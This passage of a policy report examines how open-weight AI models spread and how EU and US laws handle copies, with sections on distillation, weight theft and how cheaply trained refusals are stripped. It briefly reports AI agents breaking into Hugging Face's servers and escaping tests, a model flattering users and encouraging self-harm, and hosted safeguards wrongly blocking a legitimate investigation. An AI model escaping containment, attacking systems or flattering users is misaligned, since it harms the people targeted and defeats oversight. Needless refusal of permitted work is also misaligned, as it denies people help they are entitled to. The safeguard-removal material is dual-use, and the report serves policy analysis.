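# Regulating AI models that are widely copied: safeguard mandates, compute controls, distribution limits and liability

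## How AI models are copied, and where a rule can apply

Many rules on advanced AI place duties on the developer, the organisation that trains a model. A safeguard mandate requires the developer to assess whether the model could help someone do things like make a weapon or break into computer systems, and to add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving that help. Such a mandate depends on the developer controlling the model, but a trained model is a file that people can copy. Once the same model, or an equally capable one, runs on someone else's machines, a duty on the developer may achieve much less, and legislators have to consider who else could detect or prevent misuse.

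### Weights and safeguards

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts them in the billions. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and calculates with them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough hardware can therefore run the model without the training data or anyone's permission.

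With a hosted, or closed, model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests over the internet. Anthropic's Claude is an example. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from models that a firm keeps to itself, through several kinds of online access, to releases that include the training data and code. People often call any downloadable model "open source", though most developers of such models publish the weights but not the training data. For controlling misuse, the distinction that matters is whether people can download the weights.

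A person who has a model's weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small amount of data. This takes far less computation than training from scratch. Most uses of fine-tuning are ordinary, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to drafting legal documents, but it can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

Safeguards can be built into a model's weights or added around the model. Developers build them in by training the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. External safeguards include filters on questions and answers and checks on who opens an account. A provider of a hosted model can use both kinds. A developer who releases weights can publish a filter with them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model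 Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. Built-in safeguards are copied with the weights, though fine-tuning can often remove them.

### Five routes out of the developer's control

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to people whom the original developer can neither monitor nor refuse. It happens through open release, derivatives, distillation, theft or leaks, and independent training. The original developer fully controls only the decision to release, though withholding the weights also prevents derivatives that others could download. The developer can hinder distillation and theft but has no power over what another developer trains.

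Open release is the most obvious way that models are copied. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. The Chinese firm Moonshot AI released the more capable Kimi K3 in 2026. That year, governments and companies argued publicly over whether such releases should continue.

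A derivative is a modified copy of a released model. Derivatives edited so that they no longer refuse requests are called "abliterated", and CBS News found more than 8,000 entries when it searched Hugging Face for that word. A user who wants a model without refusals therefore doesn't need to know how to make one, though the count doesn't measure how many people use these models or what they use them for.

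Distillation transfers a model's abilities without copying its file. Someone asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The post also accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and says that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar charge against six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China has publicly rejected such claims.

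According to Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the volume of exchanges is a crude measure of how much the copying laboratories gain, because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse, and learning to use those answers well is itself a research problem.

Developers can make distillation harder. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, in The Straits Times, reported Anthropic's statement of 12 October 2026 that new defences had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning text that distillers obtained by about 90 to 99 per cent, by the company's own measurement on its own service. But one provider's defences may only push distillers towards other models. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reported Anthropic's claim that Zhipu, the Chinese developer also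 known as Z.AI, turned to an older Claude model and to another laboratory's model when the defences spoiled its attempts. Anthropic expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Account checks also cannot block every source of data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that foreign developers have been buying logs of legitimate users' conversations with the models.

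The weights of a hosted model could spread through theft or a leak, without the developer deciding to release them. In the simplest case, an employee copies the file onto a drive. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public instance as of December 2025, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against less capable attackers, such as organised cybercriminals and insiders. Its researchers think a developer could introduce these controls within six to twelve months.

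Finally, another developer may build a comparable model independently. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose results on several standard tests were comparable to those of OpenAI's hosted model o1. The boundary between independent development and distillation is in dispute even in this case, since DeepSeek is one of the companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation. But a laboratory with enough chips, data and skilled people does not need its rival's outputs, and a safeguard mandate on the rival will not slow it down.

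### No recall and no view

Most of the difficulty in regulating released model files comes from two properties. The first is that nobody can recall a file after its release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Had the fault appeared in gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, OpenAI could have withdrawn the file and published a better one, but copies already downloaded would have kept working. A repository can take down a listing, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but more determined users will look for a copy elsewhere. A developer also cannot make anyone install a fix.

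The other property is that the maker cannot monitor how the file is used. Anthropic found, banned and reported accounts that were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News notes that the company could do so partly because it runs the system itself. A developer receives no usage data from a copy on a private machine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists some substitutes. A developer can study abuse of comparable hosted models, watch the derivatives that people post in public, or embed a hidden mark in the model so that investigators can trace its copies, although such marks are harder to maintain once the weights are public. These methods can reveal what kinds of misuse exist, but they will seldom identify the person responsible, and they don't let the developer cut that person off.

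### From the chip to the harmful act

A law can apply to actors other than the developer. Several are involved between the manufacture of a chip and a harmful act, and they differ a good deal in what they can observe.

| Link | Whom a law could address | What that actor can see | What that actor can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, exporters, resellers | Who buys, how many, and the stated destination | A sale, but not what the buyer later computes |
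| Training | The developer; a cloud company that rents out the machines | The developer sees the data and the test results; the cloud company sees the customer and the amount of computation | A training run; the developer can also leave out dangerous data |
| Weights | The developer, or whoever else holds the file | What the model can do in tests, and who has access to the file | A release; some thefts |
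| Hosting | Repositories and other sites that offer models | What people upload, how they describe it, how often others download it | A listing, but not the copies already taken |
| Running | The provider of a hosted model; a cloud company; the user | The provider sees accounts, questions and answers; a cloud company mostly sees a paying customer and a busy machine | An account or a rented machine; on private hardware, only the user can stop anything |
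| Harmful act | Firms that make DNA to order, banks, operators of computer networks, the police | The suspicious order, payment or intrusion | The act itself, whichever model helped with it |

For a hosted model, a single company may handle everything from training the model to running it. It tests the model, holds the file, reads the traffic and can close an account, so a safeguard mandate can cover all of this by applying to that one company. Releasing the weights divides these powers among people who may never have heard of one another. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for a harm.

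A law could still act on distribution chokepoints, the few intermediaries that many users depend on, such as repositories, cloud hosts, app stores and payment firms. How much users need one depends on hardware. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A user without that equipment has to rent it or use a site that runs the model for them, and either way a company knows its customer. A small model on a laptop needs no intermediary after the download.

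Unlike controls at the earlier links, a control at the last link can work regardless of where the help came from. A firm that screens orders for synthetic DNA can flag a dangerous sequence whether the customer used a hosted model, a copy with its safeguards removed, a stolen model or a textbook. But each kind of harm needs a separate control, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms that involve AI.

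### What it means for a rule to work

No rule can make misuse impossible. Casper and colleagues concede that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so they say the practical aim of technical protections is to make harmful modification sufficiently onerous. From here on, this report considers a rule to work if it reduces or delays harmful uses, compared with not having the rule, without placing an unacceptable burden on lawful uses.

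In this test, "fewer" refers to harmful acts. Refused prompts and banned accounts are easier to count, but a refused user may move to another model, as Zhipu allegedly did. The value of "later" depends on whether somebody uses the time. A six-month delay is worth a lot to a software company that fixes its weak points in that time, but almost nothing otherwise. Tse and colleagues treat the net risk of open release as depending on how fast defenders adapt compared with how fast attackers' capabilities grow.

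Restrictions on AI models can hinder lawful uses, and this harm is easily overlooked because the people affected are not in the news. Open weights let a hospital keep patient data on its own premises and let researchers examine a model's internals, which an online service does not permit. Restrictions on hosted models can also block lawful work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation, but the safeguards on leading hosted models wrongly classified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. According to CBS News, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead.

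Whether a rule passes the test also depends on whom it is meant to stop. Tse and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models, distinguish four grades of actor by skill and resources. Three adversaries are enough for judging laws. A casual user uses whatever is readily available and does not modify weights. A skilled criminal group can fine-tune a model, rent machines under false names and wait. A state has its own experts and computing centres, and may be able to train its own model or steal one.

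A refusal or a missing listing may be enough to deter a casual user, but it will delay a criminal group only until the group finds or makes another copy. RAND's 262 controls are meant to stop criminals and insiders, and a state's intelligence service is harder to stop. Limits on chip sales could slow a state that wants to train a large model, but they don't affect a casual user who downloads a small one.

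The three are also connected. Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. A safeguard that only experts can remove therefore protects against casual users until one expert shares a stripped copy. After that, its effect depends on whether anyone can keep that copy hard to obtain.

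## What the law requires of developers, and what it says about copies

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on whoever first offers a model on the EU market. Three US states have since imposed duties on AI developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which had unusually detailed rules for copies and modified copies of models.

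Whether these laws cover a model depends mainly on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A compute threshold is the amount above which a duty applies. The table compares the EU's rules for the most capable models with the laws of California and New York.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter tier | Providers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ FLOP; no revenue test | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
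| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |

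For a model that people copy, it also matters whether the law covers open-weight releases, whether its duties extend to derivatives, and whether those duties continue after the developer loses control of the file.

### Open weights under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the Act's two tiers. The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on them. It normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

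The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale damage. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this tier if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is not among the most capable, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving a model out. This is sensible for open-weight models, since their safeguards may not last as long as their capabilities.

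The Act applies to developers that publish their models' weights, wherever they are based. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is the developer who uploaded it, not the repository. A free and open-source licence excuses a provider from the documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence for non-commercial use only does not qualify, though the Commission allows narrow, proportionate restrictions for public safety. These exemptions do not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, so a laboratory that publishes such a model has the same basic duties as one that keeps it on its own servers.

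A developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that firm becomes the provider, and the Commission can hold it responsible. The Commission has much less recourse when someone in Europe finds a copy and runs it at home.

When a model is distilled, or trained on another model's answers, the Commission counts the computation used to produce those answers, unless they are publicly accessible. It leaves out the computation used to train the other model. A distilled model could therefore gain a good deal from a much larger one and still fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could move it into the stricter tier by decision, but would first have to notice and assess it.

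### What remains of the duty after a release

The legal duties of a provider of a systemic-risk model continue after release. The Commission treats the model's lifecycle as lasting from the start of the main training run through its availability on the market and its use, and it expects the provider to assess and reduce risks throughout. But a provider has few ways to assess or reduce the risks of a copy it cannot see or change.

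The more practical instructions are in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the systemic-risk tier. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The Code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warning downstream users about risks. In practice, open-weight developers therefore have to take most of the precautions available to them before release.

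Signatories of the Code promise to protect a model's weights against theft until they securely delete the weights or make them available for download. The commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download, since there is little point in guarding weights when a better model is public. One laboratory's open release can therefore exempt other laboratories' weaker models from the commitment.

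Developers must keep reporting incidents after release. The Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. But the developer of a downloaded model has to learn of such an incident from a victim, a researcher or the police.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, a French firm known for open-weight models, among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. The Act still binds them wherever it applies to their models, and they must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their measures meet the law and warns that they may receive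 more requests for information.

The Commission can also have a model recalled from the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned this power publicly in September 2026, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would require the provider of a hosted model to stop serving it in Europe, but for an open-weight model it would remove little more than the developer's own listing.

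### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognises that someone may turn an existing model into a new one, but it does not state when that person takes on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's test, a modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

An invented example shows how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below that level. Take an open-weight model with 200 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

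6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is in the systemic-risk tier, and a third of its training compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Now suppose that someone fine-tunes it on 100,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 10⁸ tokens in all:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. To become a provider, this person would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens, which is a project for a large company. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model. The fine-tuning in the example would still be nearly 28,000 times too small.

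More ambitious modifications usually fall short as well. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques that improve a finished model's abilities. Most raised test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The Commission chose a relative measure partly because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on it, so a fixed threshold would have treated those who modify large and small models unequally. It also wanted to avoid burdening the many firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

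Compute is a poor measure of the change that matters most here. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly alters a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing a model's refusals may alter the risk a great deal while using almost no compute. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that someone who removes refusals is a provider anyway. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. A provider must also supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a copy without refusals for free may not qualify. The people behind the thousands of "abliterated" entries on Hugging Face probably have no provider's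 duties.

Some responsibility may then stay with the original developer. The Commission defends the one-third threshold by arguing that a provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can be expected to foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals, and to consider them in its risk assessment before release. This is probably the most important point in EU law on derivatives, although it is an inference from non-binding guidelines.

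If a modifier does cross the threshold, their documentation need only cover the modification and its new data. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of assessing and reducing risk. A modifier can also come under the Act through the finished product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose changes turn an AI system into a high-risk one, such as a tool for screening job applicants, may become the provider of that system. This depends on what the system is for and would seldom apply to a general chatbot without refusals.

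### The first enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions concerned safety and security, outside evaluation, and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese firms were among the recipients. A request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

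In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies over incidents in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers. Because the models were running under their developers' control, these cases will clarify what the Act requires during internal testing, but not what obligations a developer has once other people hold the weights. The question about monitoring models on the market is closer to that problem, and open-weight developers' answers would be worth reading if the Commission publishes them.

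Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That includes some widely copied ones, such as the first version of DeepSeek's R1.

### California and New York

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harms it covers include help with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for such risks, decides whether its protections are adequate and secures its model weights.

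California's law does not exempt open-weight models. A developer must publish its report on a new model when it makes the model available for others to use, copy or modify, which includes posting the weights. The developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but the law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test for derivatives and does not specify when a third party who modifies the model takes over responsibility for it.

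SB 53 also doesn't address copies outside the developer's control in any detail. The framework must cover the security of *unreleased* weights, so that part of the duty ends when the weights are published. The duty to report critical incidents continues, but here too an open-weight developer will have little information to report.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was stronger than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have covered certain models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. It now differs from California's law mainly in administration, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher penalties for repeat violations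 and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The two laws are likely to have much the same effect on a copy held on a private machine.

### Publishing a plan and having a safeguard

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety plan, but not to have a safeguard that works, though public debate often treats these duties as the same. The developer writes its own plan and complies by following it, even if the plan promises little. A developer could state openly that users can remove its model's refusals, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and release the weights. The law itself would not have made the copied model any safer. It would still have some value, because the public and the state's attorney general could hold the company to its published plan. Companies may be reluctant to publish a weak plan, and a company that contradicts its own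 plan risks a fine.

Under the EU's stricter systemic-risk tier, providers must reduce the risks they identify, so a document alone is not enough. The Commission expects their measures to be effective, adequate and proportionate, but providers still have a good deal of freedom in choosing them. Nobody has yet established what "effective" means for a safeguard that others can remove.

The clearest duty to have a safeguard is a narrower one, from a 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act that bans systems that produce sexual images of children, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that it also covers placing a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. A provider that sold an image generator without these measures would break the law even if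 it had published an excellent plan. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). One of the first difficult questions is likely to be whether a refusal that a user can remove in an afternoon counts as a "reasonable" measure. The Commission was still taking comments on draft guidelines when the ban began.

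### SB 1047 and the copies a developer no longer controls

California's SB 1047 was aimed at the most dangerous AI capabilities. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The bill defined a derivative broadly, to include an unmodified copy, a copy altered without fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning that exceeded that amount and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model, and the modifier became its developer. The fine-tuner in the example above would have used 1/250,000 of the compute threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible for taking precautions against what that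 person did.

Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or enabling such harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Testing only the model as shipped would not have been enough, because the developer also had to consider how others could modify it.

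The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Early drafts alarmed people who worked on open models, who could not have complied, and Wiener narrowed the provision. In the final text, a full shutdown covered only the model's training and the copies and derivatives the developer controlled. SB 1047's other main duty, the duty of care, also applied to foreseeable events after the developer lost control of the model, but the developer had to meet it while still in control.

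Opponents thought this required too much of developers. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that the bill would discourage open release and harm academic research. Other critics compared models to general-purpose tools such as electric motors, whose makers are not held responsible for everything people build with them. Supporters replied that the standard was reasonable care, which does not require a developer to foresee everything or prevent every harm. They also pointed to the $100 million threshold, which excluded start-ups and universities, and to the amended shutdown clause.

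These replies address the fear of unlimited responsibility, but they do not resolve the hardest case, a model that can give serious help with a biological weapon and whose refusals are easy to remove. If reasonable care allowed the developer to publish that model's weights, the duty regarding derivatives would have little force. If it did not, the bill would have prohibited the open release of models at that level of capability until better safeguards existed. A supporter can accept this prohibition and say that the law should stop exactly such releases. An opponent can answer that it would greatly burden lawful users and would not bind a foreign laboratory that published an equal model. The dispute then depends on how much a released model adds to what people could already do, and on how soon an equivalent would appear elsewhere. The bill left the meaning of reasonable care to be worked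 out in practice, but it was vetoed before that could happen.

Newsom objected instead that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. This is a reasonable objection to any law with a compute threshold, including those that California and New York later adopted. It shows that the bill might have attached duties regarding derivatives to the wrong models, not that such duties are a mistake.

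### Regulating the modifier directly

If the original developer cannot control what others do to its model, the obvious alternative is to regulate those who modify it. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford examine this option for the EU and the UK. They define downstream developers as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else built.

One argument for placing duties directly on those who modify models is that duties on the original developer can fail even when the developer breaks no rule. If a laboratory trained its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and somebody else reversed that training, the regulator would have no power over that person. A company might also exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to modify models in ways the law forbids to the parent. Direct duties would let a regulator intervene. Well-meaning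 firms would also learn from them what to check, since fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Even a simple duty to register would give governments a better idea of who modifies powerful models and how.

Their sketch of a rule starts with models that the law already covers. Anyone who modified such a model would be covered if they had knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards, or if they had some other reason to think the modification might create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or much better results on tasks in a dangerous field. They would have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had contained it, for instance by running the model only in a restricted environment. The first condition would cover the maker of an abliterated copy, whom the EU's compute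 test almost certainly misses.

The proposal raises several doubts. There are very many downstream developers. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modifications, and a Microsoft service for adapting OpenAI's models whose client organisations grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs could drive small firms out of the market and leave it to the large ones. Some modifiers would lack the skill or information to judge the risk, and others would ignore the law because they did not expect anyone to enforce it. Verifiable cases of serious harm from a modified model were also scarce when Williams and colleagues wrote, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

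Williams and colleagues therefore recommend a more gradual approach, in which governments first issue voluntary guidance and require original developers to take likely modifications into account, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governments would impose duties on modifiers only if modified models continued to cause harm. But Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the duties they consider for original developers, such as screening customers or monitoring what they do with a model, are impractical for open models. This makes the first step weakest for the models that spread most easily.

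Direct regulation has a similar weakness against the three kinds of adversary. It would reach a company that sells a modified model under its own name, and it might persuade a hobbyist not to post a copy with the safeguards removed. But a criminal group would not register, and a foreign state would have no reason to. Even so, if fewer people were willing to publish stripped copies openly, casual users would have a harder time finding one.

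## Whether safeguards survive in a copied model

The laws in force let developers choose most of their own safeguards. The safeguards that remain once a model's weights are public vary greatly in how hard they are to undo.

### Filters and account checks

Providers of hosted models usually combine several imperfect safeguards, so that a harmful request must get past all of them. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls this strategy defence-in-depth (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The model may refuse the request. If it doesn't, a filter may catch the question or the answer, and staff who monitor the service may later notice the account. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened these protections for new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

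Some invented numbers show why the layers matter. Suppose that a filter on questions, the model's own refusals and a filter on answers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their failures were independent, the share of harmful requests that got through would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Real failures are often connected, because a well-disguised question may fool the filter and the model alike, so the true share would be higher. On a downloaded copy, though, the user can leave out the filters, which are separate programs. Only the refusals then remain, and one request in ten gets through.

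Someone with a private copy can also try to get around the model's safeguards as often as they like. Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own figures, that prompts written for this purpose succeed about half the time when the attacker has ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with a hundred tries would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. The provider of a hosted model can notice dozens of failed attempts and close the account.

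### Why trained refusals are shallow

The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which is weaker than it looks in conversation. A developer first trains a model on trillions of tokens of text. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the model acquires most of its core knowledge during this stage, called pretraining. The developer then uses far less data to teach the model how to behave, often by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents usually still contains whatever information about them it picked up in pretraining. Anyone who undoes the later training can recover that information without teaching the model any chemistry.

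Fine-tuning is one way to remove a copied model's safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, mentions another way, editing the weights directly, which needs no training data.

Models can also fail to refuse harmful requests when nobody has modified their weights. The article reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology. Its staff asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. They asked each question once and did not try to get around refusals. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway.

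When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from an openly harmful one to research, the models' compliance rate rose from 17% to 42%. A model cannot check whether the person asking is really a researcher, but a hosted provider can at least ask for identification and see the account's other requests.

The pilot was small and self-funded, and Tech Against Terrorism graded the answers against its own standard, but the results are evidence against assuming that hosted models refuse and open-weight models comply. The two safest families were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. An open-weight developer can evidently train a model to refuse about as well as anyone else, but has difficulty keeping those refusals in place.

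### What removal has cost

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing, according to Toh and Jain's summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Guardrails Under Test* reports a refusal rate of about 1% after an attack of this kind. Another team that Toh and Jain cite removed a model's safeguards with roughly a hundred training examples.

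Researchers then tried methods meant to last longer. One is unlearning, further training that aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model rather than make the model withhold it. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning.

By 2026, removing a model's safeguards no longer required a research team. In May the Financial Times reported that its journalists had used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, that these had been downloaded 13 million times, and that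 he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in reporting large ones. Google called this kind of removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its models thoroughly before release.

The figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The $200 covers computing but not the researchers' time, and the ten minutes covers only running a program that someone else had already written. But the skill required has clearly fallen. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that removing safeguards once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for an average one.

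A model that has stopped refusing requests may still not be useful to a criminal. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but compliance only means that the model answered, and the answer may have been wrong. Removing safeguards can also damage a model's other abilities, and it becomes harder as models grow. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a demonstration of this removal on Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has around a trillion weights, but says nobody had publicly established whether the newest and largest releases resist it.

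Some models are far too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. But size protects the public only until someone with enough hardware removes the safeguards from such a model and offers it as an online service. People could then use it with no more equipment than they need for ChatGPT.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

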